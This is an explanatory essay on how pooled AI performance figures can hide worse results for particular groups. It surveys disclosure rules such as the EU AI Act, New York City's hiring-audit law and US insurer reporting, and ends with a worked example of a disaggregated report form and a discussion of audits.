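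Controlling for more variables can remove a gap between groups even when a better model might have narrowed it. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time for patients under 80 but only 50% of the time for older ones, because its training data contained few of them. If 5% of group A and 40% of group B are over 80, the model is right for 93% of A and 77% of B. Controlling for age removes this gap, but the model is still wrong half the time for patients over 80, and a better one might not be. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell whether such a gap comes from a badly fitted model or an unavoidable difference, since an arbitrarily poor model would pass the same test.

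A control variable can itself result from the disadvantage. Patients without a family doctor tend to arrive sicker, so adjusting for severity treats a possible effect of lacking care as a neutral fact about them. The rule of controlling only for factors settled before the AI acted doesn't prevent this, because severity is one of those factors.

Adjusting a gap helps to locate its cause but doesn't justify the result. Pfohl and colleagues want the adjusted figures published beside the ordinary ones, with controls chosen by subject experts. If age explains the gap, the developer should find more data on older patients. If borderline cases explain it, group B may need a better test or more time with a doctor. In both cases, patients in group B get wrong answers a quarter of the time, and the deployer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

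A deployer that is replacing an existing service can also compare group B's results before and after the change, which takes far fewer assumptions than comparing group B with group A. Group B's results under the old service already reflect its borderline cases and late arrivals. If doctors without the AI were right for 82% of group B's patients and the figure is now 75%, the change has made group B worse off, whatever the reason for the gap between the two groups.

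## What laws and regulators require to be disclosed

A deployer that finds its new AI system has made one group of customers worse off can usually keep that finding private. Few laws require anyone to publish results by group, and those that do cover particular uses, such as hiring. To judge a rule, a reader needs to know who must report, to whom, whether the results must be split by group, and whether the report must include the mix of cases and the denominator. The main rules compare as follows in early December 2026.

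| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Split by group? | Mix and denominator? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Developer of a high-risk system | Regulators | Yes | Describes the test data | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, instructions for use | Developer of a high-risk system | Deployers | "When appropriate" | "When appropriate" | Same dates |
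| EU AI Act, impact assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | Regulators | Names the groups, gives no results | No | From December 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | The public | By sex, race and both combined | Numbers of people, but not the mix of jobs | In force |
| US prior-authorisation rule | Health insurers in public programmes | The public | No | No | In force, first figures due March 2026 |
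| UK Consumer Duty | Financial firms | Their own boards, and the regulator if it asks | Yes | The firm decides | In force |
| US crash-reporting order | Car makers and operators | The regulator, which publishes the data | No | No miles | In force |
| US advertising law | Nobody, unless a company makes a claim | The regulator, if it asks | No | The claim must not mislead about them | In force |

### The EU AI Act

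The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit, and AI built into products such as medical devices. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must write technical documentation for each system. Annex IV of the Act lists what this file must contain, including the overall expected accuracy and "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons". The file must also describe the test data and any "potentially discriminatory impacts", so an official can work out roughly what mix of people produced the overall figure. But the list doesn't mention the number of test cases in each group, so an accuracy of 75% for older patients could come from 8 people or from 800.

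The developer keeps this file for regulators and certification bodies, and the public never sees it. Deployers get a shorter document, the instructions for use, which has a weaker disclosure requirement. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to state the system's level of accuracy, but to give its performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". The developer is the first to decide when that is, and has a reason to leave the figures out if they show an embarrassing gap.

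Group figures matter to a deployer because its mix of people may differ from the developer's. Suppose a diagnostic tool is right for 95% of patients under 70 and 75% of older ones, and the developer tested it on a sample in which a tenth were over 70. The overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 93%. A clinic where 60% of patients are over 70 should expect 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 75% = 83%. The clinic can calculate this only if the instructions give both group rates, not just the 93%. The result is still an estimate, because the clinic's older patients may be sicker than those in the developer's sample.

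Some deployers must themselves carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start to use a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Recital 96* says this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain others such as banks and insurers. The European Commission's *Article 27* exempts systems used in critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists what the assessment must contain, including the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" and the specific risks of harm to them.

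The assessment is a forecast. A benefits office must record that disabled claimants may fare badly, but the assessment doesn't require it to count a year later how many did. The office must also base its forecast partly on the developer's instructions. If the developer left out the group figures as not "appropriate", the office has to guess how each group will fare.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Until then, a hospital that wants the group results has to ask for them in the contract, and it can copy the list in Annex IV. An ordinary customer-service chatbot isn't high-risk. The Act requires only that people know they are talking to a machine, so it would not have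 required the invented help desk to break down its 84.2%.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower, but it makes employers publish bias audit results. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion in the city must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year, and must post a summary of the results online. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

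The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* sets the arithmetic. The auditor works out the share of candidates selected in each category of sex, each category of race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then divides by the share in the most selected category:

impact ratio = the category's selection rate ÷ the highest category's selection rate

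If a tool selects 24% of White men and 18% of Black women, and no category has a higher rate than White men, the ratio for Black women is 0.75. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may post a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit does not cover age or disability.

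The summary has to include the number of candidates in each category and the number whose sex or race the employer didn't know. None of the other rules in the table is as strict about counts. The auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give that category's numbers and selection rate, along with the auditor's reason for excluding it. The exclusion, which critics often cite as a loophole, therefore hides less than it appears to. If a tool assessed 10,000 people and selected 9 of the 150 in one small group, a reader can see that the group's rate was 6% and divide it by the top rate of 24% to get a ratio of 0.25. With 150 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 11%, but that whole range is far below 24%. However, a reader who looks only at the column of ratios will miss the gap.

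Pooling across jobs is a worse problem, because the rule doesn't require separate results for each job and readers can't work them out from the summary. The following example uses an invented tool that screens for two jobs.

| | Women who applied | Women selected | Men who applied | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 120 (60%) | 0.83 |
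| Drivers | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 160 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 1,000 | 420 (42%) | 1,000 | 280 (28%) | 1.00 |

The employer would publish the bottom row, in which women are the most selected category and men have a ratio of 0.67. Women did worse than men in both jobs, so this is a Simpson reversal. The rule also allows an audit to combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which mixes the data further.

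Few audits are published. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. The other 95% of employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no report may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Employers with poor ratios have the most reason to decide that they are exempt, so the published audits probably show better ratios than are typical.

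The New York State Comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, checked enforcement in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

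### Prior authorisation in US health insurance

Many American insurers won't pay for a treatment unless the doctor gets their approval first, which is called prior authorisation, and some use algorithms to help decide. In 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the public programmes for older, disabled and poorer people, issued a rule requiring insurers in those programmes to publish their results each year, starting with 2025 figures due by 31 March 2026. Insurers must post the percentages of requests they approved and denied, the percentage approved after an appeal, and the average and median time to a decision. The rule excludes drugs and requires each figure to be "aggregated for all items and services".

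Suppose an insurer handles requests for routine scans and equipment, and requests for nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The next year it asks doctors to get approval for many more routine items and starts using a stricter algorithm for rehabilitation.

| | Requests, year 1 | Denied, year 1 | Requests, year 2 | Denied, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine items | 90,000 | 2,700 (3%) | 180,000 | 5,400 (3%) |
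| Care after hospital | 10,000 | 3,000 (30%) | 10,000 | 4,000 (40%) |
| All, as published | 100,000 | 5,700 (5.7%) | 190,000 | 9,400 (4.9%) |

The published denial rate fell from 5.7% to 4.9%, although a thousand more patients were refused care after leaving hospital. The rate fell because 90,000 more requests went through a process that approved nearly all of them. The insurer doesn't have to publish the number of requests, so readers can't see that the total nearly doubled.

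Pooling can also make an insurer look worse after a change that helps patients. If this insurer had instead stopped requiring approval for 50,000 of the routine requests, it would have denied 4,200 of 50,000 requests in the second year, or 8.4%. Patients would have faced less paperwork and fewer denials, but the pooled denial rate would have risen by almost half.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, compared insurers' denial rates for care after a hospital stay with their overall denial rates in 2022. The rate for this care was about three times the overall rate at UnitedHealthcare and CVS, and more than 16 times at Humana. At UnitedHealthcare, it rose from 10.9% to 22.7% in two years, while the company was automating parts of the process. The timing doesn't prove that automation caused the rise. The figures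 that the 2024 rule requires companies to publish would show neither the rise nor the gap between kinds of care.

Read literally, the appeals figure is the share of all requests that the insurer approved after an appeal, so it can look negligible even when most appeals succeed. If patients appealed 600 of the 5,700 denials and won 500 times, the figure would be 0.5%, although 83% of appeals succeeded.

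The agency has considered finer figures. A separate 2024 rule required private Medicare insurers to compare prior-authorisation results for people with disabilities or low incomes with results for everyone else, but still pooled across all services. In December 2024 the agency proposed splitting the comparison by service. It dropped the idea in April 2025 and later that year proposed abolishing the comparison itself. The main objection to splitting is the burden on insurers, which has some merit, since a table of several thousand services would be hard to read and full of tiny numbers. Using ten or twenty categories of care would avoid most of these problems.

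### The UK Consumer Duty

The Financial Conduct Authority regulates banks, insurers and lenders in Britain. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, is based on the principle that "a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." Firms must monitor the outcomes their customers get, including from customer support, in a way that can show whether some groups get worse outcomes than others. In its guidance, the regulator specifically mentions customers in vulnerable circumstances.

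The Duty applies to AI even though it doesn't mention it. If a bank moves its support to a chatbot and customers with poor eyesight stop getting their disputed payments refunded, the bank should find out and fix it, whether the old service was good or bad. The Duty also covers what happens after launch, while the EU's impact assessment covers only predicted effects.

The Consumer Duty requires a firm to report the results to its own board at least once a year and give them to the regulator on request, but not to publish them. It also doesn't specify how firms must measure customer outcomes. One bank might count every customer who opened a chat and another only those whose chat the software marked as closed, and both could tell their boards that vulnerable customers do as well as others. When the Financial Conduct Authority reviewed insurers' monitoring in June 2024, it found that many were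 checking whether staff had completed a process, not what had happened to the customer.

I still expect the Duty to catch more of the harm described in the previous section than any other rule here, if the regulator asks for the reports and reads them.

### Crashes without miles

Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of impact. The companies don't have to report how many such cars they have or how far those cars drive. In a passage quoted in the June 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office, the regulator warns that the data "have not, therefore, been normalized or adjusted by any measure of exposure".

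The first big release, in 2022, shows how people use such numbers. For driver-assistance systems over about ten months, Tesla had reported 273 crashes and Honda, in second place, 90. News reports led with Tesla's share. Tesla had about 830,000 cars with such systems on American roads and Honda about six million, so Tesla's count was about three times Honda's in total but some 22 times Honda's per car. The per-car comparison isn't fair either, because Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, while Honda mostly depended on customers telling it, and nobody outside the companies knew how many miles drivers had covered with the systems on. The raw counts could overstate or understate the difference between the companies.

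The senators cite a Federal Register notice of May 2026 in which the regulator says it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to support like-for-like comparisons. This defence has some merit. In August 2021 the regulator opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. It didn't need a mileage figure to see that something was wrong, and waiting for one would have delayed the investigation.

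Regulators who use robotaxi crash reports as an early warning still have reason to collect mileage. Suppose a company's reports rise from 10 to 20 a month while its fleet drives three times as far. The risk per mile has fallen by a third, but a system that tracks only the number of reports will raise an alarm. A company whose fleet shrinks could become more dangerous without triggering one. Companies already know their mileage, and some advertise it.

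Mileage alone wouldn't settle disputes like the one over Tesla's claims, where the mix of roads made so much difference. The senators ask for more, including the number of vehicles, the type of road, the operating conditions, and the data and method behind any safety claim a company makes in public. Disclosing the data and method would probably do the most good. The senators also complain that Tesla redacts the details of its crashes as confidential business information, which limits what outsiders could do even with perfect mileage data.

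### Workado and the wrong kind of text

US law does not require companies to advertise the accuracy of their AI. If a company does so, the claim falls under the general ban on deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the ban, expects the company to have evidence for the claim before making it.

The commission applied this in April 2025 to Workado, a company that sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado had advertised the tool as 98% accurate and said its developers had trained it on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the commission, the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing. Independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text, and the commission's head of consumer protection said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The final order, in August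 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence.

This complaint is about the mix of texts. Suppose the tool reached 98% on academic papers and 53% on everything else. That might satisfy a journal editor, but a buyer with one academic text in ten would get 57.5% overall (0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 53%). The figure on the website would be true of academic papers and still deceptive, because most buyers would take it to apply to the texts they wanted to check.

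Advertising law helps less when a company tests its product on a representative mix of cases but the product does badly for a small group. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven other detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and the tools wrongly labelled an average of 61% of them as AI-written. A company could test its detector on a representative set of texts, in which such essays are rare, and legally advertise the average. Whether leaving out the 61% would count as deceptive depends on how a court or the commission reads the advertisement, and there have been too few cases to know. The Workado order also does not bind other companies.

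### A person to talk to

Some newer rules guarantee customers a way to reach a person instead of requiring statistics. China's first standard on human customer service took effect on 1 September 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *人民直击｜AI客服的承诺，算数吗？* (2026), an article about whether the promises of AI agents count. In one case it describes, an AI agent assured a car buyer that the price of 28,700 yuan included the transfer fee, but the salesperson then asked for another 1,000 yuan. Under most vendors' definitions, the chat with the AI agent counts as resolved.

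Lee (2026), in *Customer Service Wait Times*, reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed a law requiring companies with revenue of $500 million or more to connect customers to a live agent within 15 minutes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, adds that a company may instead schedule the conversation within one business day. A later claim that a company "meets the 15-minute standard 95% of the time" would therefore be unclear unless the company disclosed whether the 95% included scheduled calls. The Social Security line's average wait similarly looked good because it counted callbacks as no wait.

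New York City's proposal of October 2026 is the most detailed. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that it covers any company that does business in the city and any system in which technology does "substantially all" of the communicating, so old telephone menus count too. Fines would run from $525 for a first violation to $3,500 for a third. The rule was still a proposal when WilmerHale wrote about it on 17 November, and the city held a hearing two days later.

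The city's draft rule, described in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026), would require companies to say at the start that the customer is dealing with a machine. The city would presume that a company offering no route to a person was breaking the rule, and the company would have to prove otherwise. The route should be a single step, such as pressing 0, with an estimate of the wait. When nobody is free, the company could offer one of seven alternatives, such as an email address or a callback with a stated time. The rule therefore wouldn't guarantee an immediate conversation, and a person who answers might have no power to grant a refund.

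The draft would require companies to count, at least once a year, both the automated interactions they resolved without a transfer and those from people who had also used the system in the previous three days. Suppose a company counts 600 of its 1,000 interactions as resolved and finds 150 repeat contacts. If all 150 were about problems it had marked as resolved, at most 450 were actually resolved. Some customers will have come back about something else, and the count misses anyone who gave up, but it is a better check than 24 hours without contact.

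Neither number would be split by kind of request, which matters because chatbots can resolve some kinds far more often than others. Brinsa reports that the city's justification for the rule cites a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. At those rates, a shop where 80% of requests are returns and the rest are billing disputes would report about 50%. A bank with the proportions reversed would report about 25% with an equally good bot.

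Companies that comply by adding a button to reach staff will probably see their automation rates drop. For example, if a company counts 600 of 1,000 customers as "resolved" but 150 of them had given up, letting those 150 reach staff lowers the rate from 60% to 45%. Some commentators will wrongly report this as the AI getting worse.

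## Write a disaggregated report or check one

New York City's draft chatbot rule would require companies to count their resolved and repeat contacts. Few laws go even that far, so most deployers decide for themselves what to publish. They can use researchers' voluntary guidelines for reporting an AI system's performance to write a disaggregated report, which gives results, counts and uncertainty separately for each relevant subgroup.

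### The voluntary guidelines

The best-known guideline is the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with one or two pages on its intended use, its test data, and its results for single groups and combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they cite a failed 1976 lawsuit by Emma DeGraffenreid and others against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company hired women and hired Black people, so it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the women it hired were White secretaries, and the Black people it hired were men in its factories.

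A model card shows how a model performed on test data, not what happened to customers after it was deployed. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) discusses tests in both settings, and one of its warnings applies directly to deployment figures. Face-identification software can identify only the faces a separate program has detected. If testers use only images with detected faces, they will miss any group whose faces the detector overlooks. A help desk makes the same mistake if it tests its chatbot only on messages the chatbot recognised as questions.

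Barocas and colleagues also suggest reporting failure rates, because readers barely notice differences between numbers close to 100%. Success rates of 99% for one group and 90% for another look similar, but the system fails ten times as often for the second group.

Medical reporting guidelines also cover missing cases and uncertainty. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) adds 14 items, known as CONSORT-AI, to the standard checklist for randomised trials. Under these items, researchers should state which version of the AI they used, which inputs they excluded (such as scans too poor for the software to read) and what errors they found. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers models that predict illness and calls for results with confidence intervals for key subgroups.

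*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) covers diagnostic tests. Under it, researchers should say whether their data match the mix of patients expected in real use, but they need to report fairness assessments only "if undertaken". One research team's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* gives no page number for the fairness item.

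| Guideline | Applies to | Results by subgroup? | Covers real use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | A trained model | Yes, including combined groups | No |
| Barocas and colleagues | Any test of an AI system by group | Yes, including combined groups | If the tester chooses to |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | Encouraged, but not a checklist item | Yes, for patients in the trial |
| TRIPOD+AI | Studies that build or test a prediction model | Yes, with intervals | Only the study's own data |
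| STARD-AI | Studies of diagnostic accuracy | If the researchers looked | Only the study's own data |

Researchers follow these guidelines fairly well, at least in trials. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials and found that the median trial met 90% of CONSORT-AI, even though only 10 trials mentioned it and only 3 of 52 journals endorsed or required it. Despite the high median, many trials did not report the version of the algorithm.

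### Proposals for systems in use

No comparable checklist has become standard for a system in daily use. *AI as an intervention* calls for new guidelines on monitoring after deployment. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), heard repeated requests for such guidance in its workshops and literature review. Several proposals from 2026 cover parts of the problem:

- *PRISMA-LLM* (2026), a checklist for reviews of scientific literature, has researchers report how many records AI, people or both processed. A help desk could report its cases the same way.
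- *The Last Human Gate* (2026) sets out rules for measuring automated review work. The analyst fixes the population of cases at the start, keeps returned cases in the denominator, and treats a supplier's unrecorded hours as missing data. Without that last rule, a company that moves work to contractors can appear to have automated it.
- *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not confirm that the model a provider had tested was the one it was serving. A deployer should therefore give the model's version and the dates of measurement.
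- *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes public records for important clinical AI systems, with local test results, incidents, complaints and significant concerns about subgroups.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) lists the technical and safety features of 30 widely used agents. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common format for test results.

*KnowBench* (2026) shows how much a single missing count can matter. It reports that clinicians keep 97.99% of an AI's draft in the final document, but that figure covers only finalised documents, and the paper doesn't report how many drafts clinicians abandoned before signing. If they abandoned 200 of every 1,000 drafts and all the drafts were of similar length, they would have kept about 78% of everything the AI wrote.

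The figure also mixes medical content with standard template text that nobody meant to change. If nine-tenths of a typical document were template, 97.99% would mean that clinicians changed about a fifth of the rest. The paper acknowledges both gaps and warns readers to interpret the headline figure accordingly.

### A one-page report form

The form below is filled in for the invented help desk whose success rate rose from 78% to 84.2%. A dagger (†) marks entries made up to complete the form. In this version, 400 hard cases still arrive each month, the AI passes 200 of them to staff, and 100 of the customers give up.

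| Entry | Month before the AI | Month with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| One case is | One customer's problem, however many messages† | Same† |
| Success means | A reviewer outside the team finds the problem solved† | Same† |
| All incoming cases | 1,000 | 1,300† |
| Mix | 60% easy, 40% hard | 69% easy, 31% hard† |
| Coverage | None | 1,000 cases, or 77%† |
| Successes on cases the AI kept | None | 842 (84.2%) |
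| Remaining cases, handled by staff | 960†, with 780 successes (81%†) | 200†, with 110 successes (55%†) |
| Abandoned cases, counted as failures | 40† | 100† |
| Success on all incoming cases | 78% | 73.2%† |
| The same, standardised to the old mix | 78% | 68.8%† |
| Comparison used | | The previous month, without random assignment† |
| Not measured | | People who couldn't open the chat, disabilities that customers didn't mention, and later months† |

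The second half of the form gives failures by group, with 95% intervals. It counts each case in the group where it started, no matter who handled it.

| Group | Cases before | Failed before | Cases after | Failed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case, other customer | 540† | 10% (8–13%)† | 810† | 11% (9–13%)† |
| Easy case, vulnerable customer | 60† | 10% (5–20%)† | 90† | 20% (13–29%)† |
| Hard case, other customer | 320† | 40% (35–45%)† | 320† | 58% (52–63%)† |
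| Hard case, vulnerable customer | 80† | 40% (30–51%)† | 80† | 70% (59–79%)† |

The 84.2% is still correct, but the report now also shows a five-point fall across all customers and a nine-point fall at the old mix. The staff's rate fell from 81% to 55% mostly because the AI left them only hard cases. They used to settle between 60% and 67% of hard cases, depending on how many of the 40 abandoned cases were hard.

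Failures rose clearly for both kinds of customer with hard cases. The doubling of failures among vulnerable customers with easy cases could be chance, since the intervals overlap, so the desk should check it against the next few months of data.

A press release with room for one sentence could say that the AI settled 84% of the cases it kept, while success across all customers fell from 78% to 73%.

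### Five questions for a reader

Most readers will see a headline figure without a completed form. They can ask the deployer five questions, and any question left unanswered limits how they should use the figure.

| Question | If there is no answer |
|---|---|
| How many cases came in, and what happened to those outside the figure? | Do not rely on the figure |
| What counts as success, and who decides? | Do not rely on the figure |
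| What is the comparison, and did the mix change? | Do not treat the figure as evidence of improvement |
| Which group does worst, and how many cases does it have? | Do not assume that the service works for everyone |
| Which version and dates does the figure cover, and who checked it? | Treat the figure as provisional |

The first question matters most because, without an answer to it, readers may not know whether the rate rose or fell. The help desk left 300 cases out of its 84.2% figure, so its true rate could be anywhere from 65% to 88%, which could be below or above the old rate of 78%.

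### Which groups to publish

A deployer can't usefully publish results for every possible group. Barocas and colleagues note that a small number of groups is much easier to test well, and that well-known evaluations often choose groups that are already disadvantaged. A deployer can publish its list of groups in advance, add to it later, and explain any groups it drops.

A fixed list can't include groups that nobody has thought of. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes that anyone who suspects a problem with an AI system be able to report it, and that an organisation combine the reports to look for patterns. Like the advocates' interviews about the Social Security line, the reports can't give a failure rate. But if ten blind customers report that the chat doesn't work with their screen readers, the deployer knows which group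 to add to the list.

### Small numbers

Some groups are so small that a published result could expose individuals. Suppose six deaf customers had hard cases and five of those cases failed. Anyone who knows one of the six could guess how that person's case ended. This hardly matters if the case was about a late parcel, but it could matter a great deal if it was about treatment at a clinic. The US agency that runs Medicare therefore doesn't allow researchers to publish counts from 1 to 10 from its patient data.

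Leaving out one group's count often doesn't keep it secret. If the help desk publishes 348 failures in total and the counts for three of its four groups (90, 18 and 184), anyone can subtract to find that the fourth group had 56. To prevent this, the desk would also have to hide a second group's count or the total.

Suppression can also hide harm. A deployer that splits disabled customers into ten categories with eight failures in each could suppress all 80 failures. To avoid this, the deployer can:

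- pool several months or merge small groups, as it would to get more precise estimates;
- publish one combined failure rate for all the suppressed groups, with the number of cases;
- give the exact figures to an outside checker.

Mitchell and colleagues mention differential privacy, which protects people by adding random noise to the data or the results. If the noise changed the number of failures by up to three, 56 out of 80 would become somewhere between 66% and 74%, which is still useful, but 5 out of 6 would become somewhere between 33% and 100%, a range too wide to be useful.

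Privacy is the only good reason to suppress a result. If a result is merely unreliable, the deployer should publish it with its uncertainty interval, since readers can already see from a wide interval that the result is imprecise.

### A floor for the worst group

A deployer can also set a floor, a result that no group may fall below. The floor can be a fixed level, such as 50% success, or each group's own result before the AI, perhaps minus a small margin. At the help desk, a 50% floor would flag both groups with hard cases, while a floor five points below the old rates would also flag vulnerable customers with easy cases. The old rates are the better basis when one service replaces another, because a fixed level lets a group's results fall a long way before anyone has to act. But if the old service was already failing a group, the deployer needs a fixed level too.

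Chance makes floors hard to enforce for small groups. A group with a true success rate of 60% and only 10 cases a month would fall below a 50% floor about one month in six. With 80 cases a month, it would fall below the floor in about 3% of months. But if the deployer acts only on statistically certain breaches, it will almost never act for a small group. A reasonable compromise is to review the individual cases after any breach and change the service after a confirmed one.

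The main argument against floors is that they could make a deployer give up a large gain for most people to prevent a loss for a few. Often the deployer can keep the gain and prevent the loss. The help desk could keep its AI and send the 80 vulnerable customers with hard cases straight to staff. At 30 minutes each, that would take about 40 hours of staff time a month. The help desk would then need to check that staff do better, because their success rate is only 55%.

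A floor can also tempt a deployer to turn away customers who would lower a group's rate, so it should apply to all of the group's incoming cases, including abandoned ones.

### Who checks the figures

Barocas and colleagues point out that outsiders are more credible but usually see only a system's outputs, while the developer knows the system well but has a reason to view the results favorably. An outside checker with access to the case records combines the advantages of both.

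An audit requirement doesn't guarantee a good audit. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026) examined audit reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires from large online platforms, and found inconsistent methods and large differences in technical depth. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that organisations do not always have to disclose audit reports. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a prototype in which assessors rate the testing process and the results separately, on four levels from "lagging" to "industry leading". Separate ratings are useful because a team can test carefully and still have a system that works badly.

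The checker should examine the definitions as well as the arithmetic. The Social Security line's average wait passed its audit, although it counted callbacks as zero wait. For a help desk, the checker could draw a random sample of incoming cases, including abandoned ones, and independently decide which group each belongs to and whether it succeeded.

Checks also need repeating. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) says that most AI audits are done only once, even though systems often change without notice.

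### Objections to publishing

**Privacy.** Suppression protects people in the published tables, but the deployer must first collect data on disability or ethnicity. Barocas and colleagues warn that such data can itself cause harm, and that some people may not want anyone to evaluate results for their group, even if it would help them. A deployer can make the question optional and store the answers apart from the case files. These steps don't fully answer the objection, so a group's representatives should have a say in whether the deployer collects data on the group.

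Companies worry that publishing case volumes will help their rivals. They can round the counts or publish them once a year, and give the exact counts only to whoever checks the report. Failure rates by group reveal nothing about how a model works, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold them.

Building a new test set can be very expensive, but a deployer can review cases it already has. Reviewing 100 cases in each of four groups, at ten minutes each, takes about 67 hours. That gives each group's rate to within about ten percentage points, enough to find the help desk's largest failures but not to track small changes.

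**Selective choice of groups.** A help desk that broke down its results only by region might show no problem even if it served some other group of customers worse. Publishing the list of groups in advance doesn't prevent this, so the checker or the customers' representatives should be able to add a group.

**Gaming.** Once a published category affects someone's bonus, people may move cases between categories. Suppose the help desk relabels 20 failed cases from vulnerable customers with hard problems as easy cases from other customers. The first group's failure rate falls from 70% to 60%, and the second group's rises only from 11% to 13%. Readers could detect this from the published counts, because the first group would shrink from 80 cases to 60. Labelling cases on arrival, before anyone knows the outcome, makes this relabelling harder.

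### Whether publishing changes behaviour

The best evidence comes from Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's product was wrong for about 35% of darker-skinned women and 1% of lighter-skinned men, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). The researchers named the companies when they published the results.

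Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The new versions' error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women.

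This suggests that naming companies works, but this was not a controlled experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos the year before, so they may have been improving too. The three named companies may also have fixed only what the test measured. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the follow-up found about 17%. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only answers in which the software was at least 99% confident.

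The audit also depended on a deliberately balanced mix of photographs. Darker-skinned women appeared in about a fifth of the photographs and accounted for about three-quarters of Amazon's 8.7% overall error rate. If they had appeared in only 5%, the overall rate would have been about 4%, and the problem would have been easy to miss.

Public bodies have also responded to audits. *Can AI be Auditable?* describes the algorithm that the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used to decide which students to check for misuse of grants. After public concern, DUO gave outside auditors access to its data, and they found that the algorithm had a discriminatory effect. The government then announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students, or up to about €6,000 each. Publicity and political pressure contributed to this outcome along with the audit.

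Other cases are less encouraging. British police forces that knew their facial recognition software was biased lobbied to keep using it. In New York, investigators found few of the bias audits that the city requires employers to publish. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a study of 435 auditing tools, which concluded that the tools are not enough to turn findings into accountability.

Researchers are also more likely to write up audits that led to change than audits that companies ignored, so published audits probably make auditing look more effective than it is. A regulator could get better evidence by requiring a randomly chosen half of companies to publish a year before the rest, and having the same outside checker measure results for the worst-served groups in both halves.
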